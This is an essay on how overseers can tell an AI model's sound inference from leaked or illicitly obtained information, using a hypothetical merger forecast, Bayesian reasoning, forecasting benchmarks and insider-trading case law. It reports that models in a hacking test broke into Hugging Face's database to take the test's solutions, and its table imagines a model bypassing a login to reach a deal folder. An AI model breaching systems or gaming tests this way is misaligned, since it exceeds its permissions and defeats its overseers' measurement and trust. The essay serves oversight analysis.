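# Telling superior inference from illicit information access in capable AI systems

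## What separates a good inference from illicit access?

AI models now forecast events, from share prices to armed conflicts, and work out facts that nobody has told them. When such an answer proves right, the people who oversee the model may need to know how the model reached it, but the answer looks the same whether it came from legitimate inference or illicit access. Legitimate inference means reasoning from information the model had permission to have and use. Illicit access means getting or using information without permission, whether through an intrusion, a tip or a restricted file.

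In an invented case, an investment firm's model puts the probability of a merger between two listed manufacturers at 90% on a Monday, and the companies announce the merger that Thursday. The firm's compliance officer can think of two explanations. The model may have inferred the merger from public material: one company had cancelled an investor day, a supplier's filing mentioned a contract that would lapse on a change of ownership, and the share price had risen gradually without any news. Or the model may have seen a draft of the merger agreement that somebody had left in a shared folder.

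It matters which is true. If the model reasoned its way to 90%, its success is some reason to trust its next forecast. If it read the draft, its success is no reason to trust its forecasts of mergers whose drafts it cannot find. In that case the firm may also be in legal trouble, since a coming merger is typically material nonpublic information, the term in securities law for undisclosed information that a reasonable investor would consider important. The firm would also have a security hole to close, which other people may have used. Mistaking a leak for skill would lead the firm to overestimate the model. The opposite mistake would send it looking for a leak that never happened and leave it unaware of what its model can do with public documents.

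A capable AI system's unusually accurate answer can now plausibly be explained by good inference. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), although the most recent human forecasts were from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In 2024, the professionals had won a round of the same contest by a clear margin. Both contests use questions about future events, so the outcomes could not have leaked to the AI systems.

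### Three questions

Arguments over a case like the merger go wrong when they treat three questions as one: what information reached the model, how it got there and with what permission, and whether the conclusion depended on it.

We can know what information reached a model without knowing whether the model relied on it. Suppose the firm's logs show that the model opened the shared folder on Sunday. We then know what reached it and most of how, but the draft may have made no difference, because the public signals alone might have led the model to 90%. *TEMPO* (2026), a paper on training models to set aside what they know of later events, builds on this distinction, since a model can hold a fact in memory and still keep it out of its reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) tries to measure dependence as the share of the reasoning behind a prediction that rests on leaked information.

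If a model opened a file it had no right to open, whether its forecast depended on that file is almost all that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the next forecast. It hardly matters to the security team, because opening the file was a breach even if the file was no use.

### How outcomes reach a model

Training text is the least visible route. A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. If the cutoff is June 30, the model may remember the merger if the companies announced it in May, but not if they announced it in September. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. Ordinary articles written afterwards can reveal the outcome, even if the question never appeared in the training text.

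Published cutoffs are also approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The answer may reflect training data from after the stated cutoff, but the press had discussed a possible November visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues concede that the model could have guessed the day. Even with direct access to the model and only one date to explain, they could not determine which explanation was right.

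A model can learn the outcome from a search tool while it works. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. This can happen because site owners update pages without changing the date, and because sidebars and comments show current news next to old articles.

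A model can also enter a system without permission. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had broken into the production database of the company Hugging Face and taken the test's solutions.

The remaining source is the prompt, the text a model receives along with a request. A user may paste in a hint about the answer, knowingly or not. Developers do this too. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024.

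Each of these routes has an accidental form and a culpable one. In the merger case they might look like this:

| Route | Accident | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer collects news articles that report the merger | An employee adds confidential deal files to the training text |
| Search | A page with a wrong date slips past the date filter | The model opens a site that its instructions put off limits |
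| Another system | An administrator mistakenly gives the model's account access to the deal folder | The model gets around a login to reach the deal folder |
| Prompt | A user pastes in a long e-mail thread that happens to mention the deal | A banker feeds in the signed terms and asks for a "forecast" |

Leakage is any flow of outcome information to a model that an honest forecaster would not have had, whether deliberate or accidental. The term doesn't imply blame. Illicit access does, or at least it implies that somebody overstepped a permission. Either can occur without the other. A model that reads a misdated page revealing the outcome, through a search tool it has permission to use, has received leakage but done nothing illicit. If a model breaks into a server and finds nothing about the outcome, its access is illicit but no leakage has occurred. Accidental leakage distorts a measure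 of forecasting skill as much as stolen information does.

### Scoring a forecast and weighing a suspicion

If a forecaster's 90% estimates are sound, about nine in ten of the predicted events will happen, so the outcome of a single merger cannot show that 90% was the right figure. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The merger forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, but would have scored 0.81 if the deal had fallen through. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

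Scoring forecasts of the real future can take months or years, as Paleka and colleagues point out, so researchers often use a backtest, in which a model "forecasts" past events as if from an earlier date. For example, in December 2026 a tester might ask for the probability, as of January 1, 2025, that two firms would announce a merger by the end of March. The tester can score the answer the same afternoon, but a model with a 2026 cutoff may have read about the merger. Zhang and Stadie treat a backtest score as a mixture of skill, leakage and recency (the legitimate advantage a model has on events close to its cutoff), and they prove that the scores alone are not enough to separate the three.

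An overseer can also quantify a suspicion by multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds of illicit access before anyone considers the forecast, say 1 to 99, based on the firm's past audits. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the forecast is under illicit access than under legitimate inference. Suppose that, three days before a real merger, a model that had read the draft would forecast a probability of 90% or more in 95 cases out of 100, and a model reasoning from public signals would do so in 5 out of 100. The ratio is 95 to 5, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds by 19 gives 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%, so illicit access is far more likely than it was before the forecast but still improbable.

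If the model is a better forecaster and would reach 90% without illicit access in 30 out of 100 such cases, the ratio falls to about 3.2 and the probability of illicit access to about 3%. The same success is therefore weaker evidence of illicit access when the model is stronger, and nobody can calculate the ratio without first estimating how strong the model is.

### Passwords, published leaks and secret keys

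Permission is harder to apply as a test when someone infers something its owner meant to keep secret. In September 2008 David Kernell, a student in Tennessee, got into the private e-mail account of Sarah Palin, then governor of Alaska and a candidate for vice president. He gave the password-recovery system her birth date and ZIP code, according to SC Media's *Palin hacker appeal rejected*. The indictment, which The Washington Times (2008) quoted, described him as "researching and correctly answering" her security questions. Kernell inferred the answers from facts that a stranger could look up, but a jury still convicted him of unauthorized access and obstruction of justice, as the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Tennessee Man Sentenced for Illegally Accessing Former Governor Sarah Palin's E-Mail Account*.

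The federal computer-crime statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, shows why. The offense is to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access, and the difficulty of the access is not an element. Working out the answers to Palin's questions was not unauthorized access, but typing them in was. The phrase about exceeding access fits AI models particularly well, because it covers someone who may use a computer but uses it to obtain information they are not entitled to. A model working inside a firm usually has an account on the system, but the account does not entitle it to every folder it can technically open.

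Kernell also posted the new password and screenshots of the e-mails on a public website. People could read the screenshots there without entering anyone's account. Anyone who logged in with the password entered the account without permission, because posting a password publicly does not authorize people to use it.

Reading a leak after publication is the least clear-cut of the borderline cases. Suppose a hacker posts the draft merger agreement on an open forum and the firm's model finds it. If the firm lets the model search the open web, the model probably had permission to read the page, but it may not have permission to use it. The firm may forbid trading on stolen documents. Insider-trading law lets an analyst act on a mosaic of pieces that are each public or insignificant, but it has its own tests for what counts as public. The document's owner, the forum and the firm may all have different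 rules, so an overseer should decide whose rules apply before the model finds such a page.

Even a secret key can sometimes be inferred from public information. In public-key cryptography each user has two linked keys, one published and one secret. The secret key can in principle be computed from the public one, but the computation would take impossibly long. A toy version of one common scheme publishes the number 3,233 and keeps its factors, 53 and 61, secret. Anyone with a calculator can find those factors, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-found attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in production. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and anyone can run the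 code and check that it recovers keys, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering. Researchers can generate the keys for such a test themselves, so computing the secret one takes nothing that belongs to someone else, but using a recovered key to sign a contract in a stranger's name would be forgery.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and, the companies wrote, "have always existed," so anyone capable of the reasoning could have found them. Two days earlier, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that a discovery affecting algorithms in current use was new and valid, but had seen no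 immediate threat, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

Computer networks enforce permissions largely through encryption, and a server grants access to whoever holds the right key. A person or model that worked out the key mathematically could get in too, and might not have broken any rule before using it. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell how close these findings come to making that possible. Still, an overseer who finds a model with a secret key has slightly less reason than before to assume that it copied the key from a file.

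Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. A model that rediscovers the same mathematics from published papers will have made a legitimate inference, even if the result is unwelcome. Another model could give an identical answer after reading one of the companies' restricted files without clearance, which would be illicit access.

Whether a case is good inference or illicit access depends on what the model had permission to read and what it had permission to do with its conclusion. Difficulty is a poor guide. Getting into Palin's account was a crime, though it took just a birth date and a ZIP code. Breaking HAWK required one of the most capable models in existence, and that was research.

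## How much can be worked out from public information alone?

In the merger case, the weight of the evidence depended on how often a model would reach 90% by honest reasoning, and nobody had a figure for that. Three cases from the twentieth century give some idea of what people could work out from newspapers and reference books. In each, someone without access to a military secret wrote about it accurately enough to worry the people guarding it.

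### The bomb and the share price

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND research organization, wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb. Colleagues who knew refused to tell him. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) recounts how Alchian used a government yearbook to find which companies produced the likely metals (lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium) and followed their share prices. Shares in Lithium Corporation of America rose while the others barely moved. Alchian circulated a memo naming lithium, and the head of RAND told him to withdraw it. Alchian was right, as the bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, used a lithium compound as fuel.

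The memo is lost, and we know of RAND's reaction only from Alchian's own account, which mentions no inquiry into his sources. Economists checked his claim 60 years later by repeating the exercise with prices from old newspapers. Newhard's figures contradict Alchian's memory of a rise from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. The stock ended 1953 at $5.125, slightly lower than it began. It stood at $8.875 just before the bomb test and reached $13.125 three weeks after it.

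Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, looked only at late 1953, the period Alchian said he had used. The stock's gains became statistically significant in mid-November when measured against its average return from January through July, but they miss the usual 5% threshold if the comparison period ends in June. The gains may also have come from traders who knew the company's earnings early. On November 30 it reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year earlier. The signal was there, but it was weaker than Alchian described, and both economists knew the answer before they started.

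Naming lithium correctly would have been weak evidence of a leak. Someone who had been told the answer would name lithium practically every time, and someone guessing among four metals would name it one time in four, so the likelihood ratio is at most 4. An informed reader would do better than a guesser, because *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs, and on January 28, 1954, *The Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new top-secret one. If such a reader would pick lithium half the time, the ratio falls to 2, which would raise a 1% prior probability of a leak to about 2%.

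However, Newhard thinks the price rise before the test suggests insider information, which would mean that people who knew about the lithium program were buying the stock. Alchian's inference was still legitimate because he used only published prices, but those prices may have reflected someone else's breach.

### "Deadline"

The March 1944 issue of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* included "Deadline," Cleve Cartmill's story about an agent sent to destroy an enemy's atomic bomb. The fictional bomb used uranium-235, the form of uranium that the Manhattan Project was then secretly separating for a real bomb. The basic idea was already public, because physicists had discovered fission in 1939 and were talking openly about chain reactions within months (Wellerstein, 2014, *Death dust, 1941*). In June 1943, however, the Office of Censorship had asked newspapers and radio stations to stop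 mentioning atomic energy and uranium.

*Beyond "Deadline"* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017) describes the investigation. A counterintelligence agent visited the editor, John W. Campbell, who gave him a long history of public writing about atomic power. Two of Campbell's acquaintances, an engineer and a fellow writer, separately told investigators that the story contained only easily available information. Another agent examined Cartmill's mail, had the letter carrier question him about the story, and arranged to meet him. Cartmill insisted that nobody had given him any scientific facts.

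That was false. When an agent confronted him in May, Cartmill produced his correspondence with Campbell. According to the investigation report quoted by the Lyncean Group, a science society, he had taken most of the technical material directly from Campbell's letters and a minor part from general knowledge. Cartmill had lied about an apparently innocent source, seemingly because he wanted credit for his own expertise.

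The story's mistakes were also evidence against a leak. Wellerstein finds little truth in its specifics, and one of Campbell's letters warned that such a bomb could blow a piece of a continent off the planet. Someone with the Manhattan Project's files would have been less likely to write that. Errors aren't conclusive, since a careful thief might add a few. But investigators who look only at what a suspect got right will overestimate the odds of a leak.

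The investigators found nothing compromising, but Campbell had sources besides newspapers and magazines. A reader's comment under Wellerstein's article quotes a January 1940 letter in which Campbell described spending half a day at Columbia University discussing atomic power with nuclear researchers. Those conversations weren't public information, though they were hardly espionage, since they took place before the wartime restrictions.

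W. B. Parsons, a security officer at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, objected for a different reason. He accepted that the facts might be public but thought that putting them together in one place was a serious security problem. Campbell received a stern letter telling him to comply with the censorship request.

### Berthold Jacob's officers

The third case is a favorite of writers on intelligence, but the popular version is partly wrong. In that version, Berthold Jacob, a German journalist in exile, published a book describing the organization of Hitler's army and naming its commanders. The Gestapo kidnapped him to find out who had given him the information, and he said he had taken it all from German newspapers, including obituaries and wedding announcements that gave officers' posts.

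Jacob's book on the new German army and its leaders, *Das neue deutsche heer und seine führer* (Jacob, 1936), cannot have provoked his kidnapping, which happened more than a year before the book came out. Jacob had exposed secret rearmament and faced several treason cases over it, and the Gestapo lured him to Basel and abducted him in March 1935, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Berthold Jacob*. The library record for the book dates it to 1936 and describes an officer list current to the middle of August that year.

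His captors may have asked about his earlier articles. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Believe Nazis Shot Jewish Writer* relayed fears among exiles in Paris that the Nazis had questioned him about his contacts and copied his correspondents' names from his notebook. This was rumor, but it describes a search for informants. His release doesn't show that anyone believed a story about newspapers. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Troops Guard Basle Court as Trial of Nazi Kidnaper Opens* reported that the Nazis let him go after seven months, when Switzerland threatened to take the case to the World Court.

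The method is plausible. A wedding notice that names the bride's father as colonel of a certain regiment in Ulm identifies an officer and his rank, unit and garrison. A claim to have used this method is also easy to check, at least in principle. A historian could search newspapers printed before mid-August 1936 for each officer on Jacob's list. Any names that never appeared in print would need further investigation.

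### What thirty weak signals are worth

Each signal in the merger case could easily have an innocent explanation, so it is weaker evidence than a wedding notice, which states a fact. Suppose such a signal points toward a merger in 60% of cases where one is coming and in 40% of cases where none is. Its likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so a single signal raises a 50% probability of a merger only to 60%.

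The ratios of independent signals multiply. If 21 of 30 signals point toward a merger and 9 point away, the 9 cancel 9 of the 21 and leave 12. Since 1.5 to the 12th power is about 130, a model that starts from even prior odds should use these individually weak signals to reach odds of about 130 to 1, or a 99.2% probability of a merger.

A prior probability of 50% is high for a merger. If one in a thousand similar pairs of companies would merge in the period, the same 30 signals raise the probability to only 11%.

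The multiplication also assumes that the signals' errors are independent, but in practice signals are often wrong together, as when three newspapers repeat the same rumor. If the 30 signals are really ten reports that each appeared in three newspapers, the count is 7 against 3 instead of 21 against 9. That net difference of 4 gives odds of about 5 to 1, or a probability of 84%.

Even mild correlation between signals greatly reduces the evidence they provide together. By a standard approximation, *n* signals with a correlation of *r* between every pair provide as much evidence as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, thirty signals are equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones, and the odds fall to about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%. However many more signals of the same kind are added, they never provide more evidence in total than ten independent ones.

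A model that reports 99% confidence based on thirty overlapping news stories may have another source, or it may be treating the stories as independent evidence, a mistake people also make.

### The limits of inference

However good the reasoning, it cannot create evidence. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. If a model can learn about an event only through its inputs, then

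I(event; output) ≤ I(event; inputs),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The inputs here include the training text as well as the prompt and anything the model looks up.

An example from espionage shows what the theorem rules out. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, imagines an intelligence officer who glues a data card into a paper cup and drops the cup in the street for an agent to collect. If the officer tosses the cup exactly as litterers toss theirs, no analysis of footage of that moment can distinguish the drop from littering. An officer who sets the cup down gently to protect the card would look different on camera, and Mulligan expects AI to notice the difference, which a human watcher might miss.

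The theorem does not show who will notice. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Yilun Xu and colleagues, 2020) provides a measure that depends on the reasoner. Usable information is the lowest average error that a given reasoner's available prediction methods can reach without the data, minus the lowest they can reach with it. A reasoner with better methods can extract more from the same data. For example, a published key fully determines the secret one, but someone who cannot do the computation cannot work out the secret key from it.

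In some cases the inequality would expose a hidden input. If a model regularly outputs twelve-digit codes that a machine has just generated at random, something has given it the codes. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a merger, because nobody knows how much an ideal reasoner could infer from the public record. The results of the best human analyst or the best earlier model give only a lower bound, and the upper limit of honest inference by a very capable model is unknown. If a compliance officer objects that nobody could have worked this out from public sources, experience supports at most the claim that nobody had done so before.

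### What AI systems can infer now

AI systems have quickly become better at forecasting. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news, reasoned about it and averaged several forecasts. On questions that opened after the models' training cutoffs, it had a Brier score of 0.179, where lower is better. The crowds on five forecasting platforms, some of them prediction markets, did clearly better, with a score of 0.149. By 2026 the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from expert forecasters in both of the live contests described earlier.

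That success does not extend to every kind of evidence. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, find no proof that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialized forecasting models. They cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. They consider language models more useful when the evidence is in text and is not yet reflected in the numbers, as with company filings, policy announcements and reports of disease outbreaks. The supplier's filing in the merger case is this kind of evidence.

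Locating photographs is another task where a correct answer can look like inside knowledge. *PIGEON* (Lukas Haas and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to guess where street-level images were taken. Across locations worldwide, about 40% of its guesses were within 25 kilometers of the right spot, and it won all six matches against a leading professional player of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr. Those results are three years old, so they are a minimum for what is possible now. A photograph's file can also contain its coordinates, which a tester has to remove before crediting a model with working out the location from the image.

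Models can also identify anonymous authors. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues had language models pick out personal details in pseudonymous posts, search for people who matched, and reason about which candidate fit best. They tested the method on accounts whose owners they already knew, so they could check the answers. At its best, it found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of its identifications were correct. The best method without language models found almost none. A person identified this way might well suspect that the site had leaked account records, even though the evidence was in the posts.

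### Whether inference can replace spies

Governments have an interest in how much public information reveals. Newhard suggests that where private companies develop a country's weapons, outsiders may be able to infer military secrets from its stock market, as Alchian did. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, notes that some people think technology threatens human spying altogether, partly because stored camera footage can expose an officer's movements long afterward.

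Mulligan expects spies to become more valuable because technical collection will give nobody much of an advantage once AI makes it cheap for everyone. Mulligan compares this to betting on horse races, where the first gamblers to use statistical models made fortunes, but bettors now need them just to keep up with each other. Mulligan argues that the advantage then comes from what the models miss, such as files on computers with no network connection, foreign leaders' intentions, and hidden switches for shutting down an AI system. Mulligan's claim about spies concerns the value of adding one more human source, so it could hold even if AI produces better intelligence than spies do overall.

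Some of the examples are more convincing than others. Disconnecting a computer prevents people from copying a file remotely, but they may still be able to infer its contents. The hydrogen bomb's fuel was classified, but companies still had to mine and sell the lithium used to make it. Intentions often leave traces too, because a leader who plans an invasion has to move troops and fuel. A plan that nobody has acted on may leave none, and then a government needs someone who was present when it was discussed.

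The same distinction helps an overseer judge a model's answer. A model may be able to infer from satellite pictures and fuel purchases that an invasion is coming, but it can't infer a randomly chosen code word for the invasion. If the code word appears in its answer, the model almost certainly found it somewhere or was given it.

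## How does insider-trading law tell analysis from a tip?

Under American securities law, an investor who works out from filings and share prices that two companies are about to merge can legally buy the shares, even if the companies wanted to keep the merger secret. An investor who buys the same shares on the same day because a lawyer on the deal told him about it could go to prison. Because the two purchases look the same, judges since the 1960s have had to find other evidence to tell them apart.

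### What the government has to prove

Axelrod and Engelmyer, in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, point out that no federal statute expressly bans insider trading. Judges and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, built the offense from a general ban on fraud in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Davidowitz, in *Abandoning the 'Mosaic Theory'*, quotes a 2008 speech in which the SEC's director of enforcement listed the elements:

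- a purchase or sale of securities
- possession of material nonpublic information at the time
- breach of a duty that arises from a relationship of trust and confidence
- scienter, or guilty knowledge.

The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), a release that accompanied several new rules, takes its definitions of "material" and "nonpublic" from earlier court decisions. Information is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, and nonpublic if nobody has made it available to investors generally.

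A company's officers owe a duty to its shareholders. Outsiders can owe one to whoever trusted them with the information. Manabat's *Artificial Insider*, a law-review note on AI and insider trading, gives the example of O'Hagan, a law-firm partner who traded on advance knowledge of a possible takeover bid. O'Hagan did not work on the deal, but in 1997 the Supreme Court held that betraying the source of the information was enough to make his trading an offense. An investor who betrays nobody and simply reasons well commits no offense, even if the conclusion is exactly what the insiders know.

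### How the mosaic became respectable

Besides reading newspapers, analysts telephone companies and ask questions, so the courts had to decide how much a company official could tell them.

In March 1972 Daniel Schuman, chairman of the optical company Bausch & Lomb, met several analysts who wanted to know how its new soft contact lens was selling. He told them that the number of warranty cards coming back from customers had levelled off, and that two new products would not be ready that quarter. One firm bought 850 shares after its meeting. Another firm heard much the same and sold all 72,000 of its shares. Schuman then heard a rumor that he had leaked an earnings forecast. He telephoned an analyst to correct it and gave out the company's real estimate.

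In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Bausch & Lomb Incorporated* (1977), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed with the trial judge that only the earnings estimate was material. The judges accepted that managers may give analysts nonpublic information that merely fills "interstices in analysis," a phrase from an earlier SEC decision. The SEC had argued that everything Schuman disclosed must have been important because the shares fell 11¾ points on March 16. The judges called this inference facile. The price had been falling for weeks on bad publicity and news of competitors, and 95% of that day's trades came before Schuman gave out the estimate.

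Three years later the same court compared two analysts who had reached the same conclusion. Liggett & Myers sold cigarettes, J&B Scotch and Alpo dog food, and by the summer of 1972 its earnings were falling, but it had not announced this. On July 10 the analyst Peter Barry telephoned the company's communications director, who confirmed that Scotch sales were slowing and that a rival dog food was hurting Alpo. The director also said a preliminary earnings statement would come out in about a week. Barry had never known Liggett to issue one, so he deduced that the figures would be disappointing and wired his firm. On July 17 another analyst, Robert Cummins, asked the chief financial officer whether there was a good possibility that earnings would be down. The officer grudgingly said yes and asked him to keep it confidential. Cummins wired his firm too.

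In *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers, Inc.* (1980), the Second Circuit noted that the two wires were substantially the same, but held that Cummins had received material information and Barry had not. A skilled analyst, the court wrote, may piece "seemingly inconsequential data together with public information into a mosaic." Barry had inferred bad earnings from an unusual announcement, while Cummins had heard about them from the chief financial officer. The court could learn this only from the analysts' testimony about their telephone calls, not from the wires, and even then it found considerable room for doubt about whether Cummins's tip was material.

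In 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding told Raymond Dirks, an analyst of insurance companies, that fraud had vastly inflated the company's assets. Dirks interviewed employees, some of whom confirmed the fraud, and discussed what he had learned with clients. Five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of their holdings in the company, and the SEC censured Dirks for passing on inside information.

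The U.S. Supreme Court cleared Dirks in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). It held that possessing nonpublic information does not alone create a duty to stay out of the market. The recipient of a tip takes on that duty only if the insider breached a duty by giving the tip and the recipient knew or should have known this. A breach depends largely on whether the insider stood to benefit personally, and the employees who talked to Dirks were exposing a fraud. The Court also called it commonplace for analysts to "ferret out and analyze information," often by questioning insiders, and Davidowitz reads this passage as apparent approval of the mosaic method.

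By 2000 the SEC was worried that companies were giving favored analysts advance warning of earnings. Its Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure," requires a company that gives material news to market professionals to give it to the public as well. The SEC compared such favors to ordinary tipping, because in both cases a few people profit from "superior access to corporate insiders, rather than from their skill, acumen, or diligence." Under the SEC's release, a company may still give an analyst an immaterial fact even if, "unbeknownst to the issuer, that piece helps the analyst complete a 'mosaic'" that is material as a whole. But it may not disclose a material fact to an analyst by breaking it into harmless-looking pieces.

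The SEC judged whether a fact is material by what a reasonable investor would notice, so a fact does not become material just because an unusually good analyst sees what it means. The same applies when an AI model infers a merger from a supplier's filing. But the standard could change if most investors came to use such models, because a reasonable investor would then see significance in details that now look trivial. Company officials could then share fewer details without disclosing material information.

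Davidowitz thinks the mosaic method is already illegal when the pieces come from insiders, because collecting them amounts to collecting tips. Neither the SEC nor the courts have gone that far, but the argument has some force when the pieces are all of the same kind. Davidowitz cites the columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin's example of an analyst who asks the manager of a Gap store how sales are going. One store's sales are immaterial in a chain that large, but an analyst who collects figures from enough stores may be able to closely estimate the company's sales before it reports them. Few analysts have the patience for this, but a model can e-mail a thousand store managers in an afternoon.

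### Trading on a tip, or just with one

The mosaic doctrine covers an investor who has only harmless pieces of information, but it helps less when the investor has done good research and also received a tip. Courts usually describe the offense as trading "on the basis of" inside information, but they disagree about what the phrase means.

Axelrod and Engelmyer trace the disagreement to three appeals in the 1990s. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), the defendant argued that public information had led him to the stocks. The Second Circuit replied that the government only had to prove that he knowingly possessed the inside information. In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit thought this rule would catch trades that involved no fraud, and required proof that the trader had used the information. To make such proof feasible, it held that possession creates "a strong inference" of use,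 which the trader can rebut with evidence. The Ninth Circuit also required use in *United States v. Smith* (1998), but because the case was criminal, it refused to presume use against the defendant.

The SEC tried to settle the matter in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1, under which a trade is "on the basis of" inside information if the trader was aware of the information at the time. It reasoned that someone who is aware of inside information inevitably uses it. Some commenters wanted a general defense for traders who could show they had not used what they knew, but the SEC refused because such a defense would have brought back the uncertainty it was trying to remove.

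The standards lead to different results for the same person. Suppose a fund manager spends two weeks studying the two manufacturers in the merger case and on Friday writes a memo recommending that her fund buy shares in one of them. On Monday a lawyer on the deal, in return for a favor, tells her that the companies will announce on Thursday that they are merging. She buys on Tuesday.

| Standard | What the other side must show | What her memo is worth |
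|---|---|---|
| Knowing possession (*Teicher*) | She knew the tip when she bought | Nothing as a defense |
| Use, with an inference (*Adler*) | She had the tip, from which the court infers that she used it | It may rebut the inference, if she can explain why she bought on Tuesday |
| Use, without the inference (*Smith*) | She used the tip, beyond reasonable doubt | It may create the doubt, unless her messages or the timing point to the tip |
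| Awareness (Rule 10b5-1) | She was aware of the tip when she bought | Nothing, unless she had committed herself to the trade before Monday |

The exception in the last row is a defense for trades planned beforehand. Under the version the SEC adopted in 2000, the manager would need a binding contract, an instruction to someone else or a written plan that predated the tip. That arrangement had to specify the amount, price and date, set a formula for them, or leave her no further influence over the trade. Her memo did none of this, since it left her free to change her mind. If on Friday she had told her broker in writing to buy 10,000 shares on Tuesday at the market price, and then left the order alone, she would have a defense, but she would lose it if she doubled the order after the lawyer's call.

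Good research may well explain why a trader bought, but not why she bought on Tuesday or why she bought so much. Under a use standard, someone has to separate the influence of her research from that of the inside information. The awareness standard makes that unnecessary, but it sometimes punishes a person who would have made the same trade anyway. The AI equivalent would be treating an answer as tainted because the model had opened the restricted file, without asking whether the answer depended on it.

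Which standard applies still varies from court to court. The Eleventh Circuit followed *Adler* again in 2016 and ignored the SEC's rule, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which gave them more freedom to reject the awareness standard. Axelrod and Engelmyer think this may favor the use standard.

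### Raj Rajaratnam's mosaic

The best-known test of the mosaic defense came in 2011, when federal prosecutors in Manhattan tried Raj Rajaratnam, co-founder of the hedge fund Galleon. *Lessons from the Galleon Prosecution* (Cohen, Abernethy and Bernhardt, 2011) reports that his lawyers did not dispute that he had received some confidential information and traded in the companies it concerned, but contested whether the information was material and nonpublic and whether he had relied on it. The jury heard about Galleon's teams of researchers, who traveled, interviewed executives and analyzed data. A defense expert testified that a reasonable investor could have made the same trades using public sources.

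Even if the expert was right, the testimony showed only what an investor could have done, not how Rajaratnam reached his decisions.

Gregg Jarrell, a University of Rochester professor and the defense's star expert, also testified that Rajaratnam had lost money overall on the stocks in question because he lost about $67 million on the chip maker AMD. The prosecutors, who put his gains at $63 million, replied that Jarrell had counted trades from weeks after AMD's announcement, which came during the financial collapse of October 2008. They also said that a trade does not have to succeed to be illegal, as Courthouse News reported in *No Middle Ground as Rajaratnam Trial Closes*.

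The prosecution had 45 intercepted phone calls to play. In one, from September 30, 2008, Rajaratnam discussed AMD's upcoming deal with Danielle Chiesi, who later pleaded guilty to taking part in the scheme. He said the deal had been "widely speculated," and added, "What people don't know is the time." They correctly expected the announcement on October 7, according to Courthouse News' *Final Wiretap Blasts Key Rajaratnam Defense* (2011). The defense was therefore partly right, because there was already public speculation about the deal. But that speculation did not include the date, and a trader can make a great deal of money by knowing when a deal will be announced.

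Other calls concerned how the trading would look. Rajaratnam advised Chiesi to "buy and sell, buy and sell," which prosecutors described as a way to create an alibi. According to Courthouse News' *Mosaic Defense?*, they also said the recordings showed him trying to create an "e-mail trail" and keep a "corporate record." A real analyst produces such a trail in the course of working, but once the jury had heard someone plan one, any research file from Galleon was weaker evidence.

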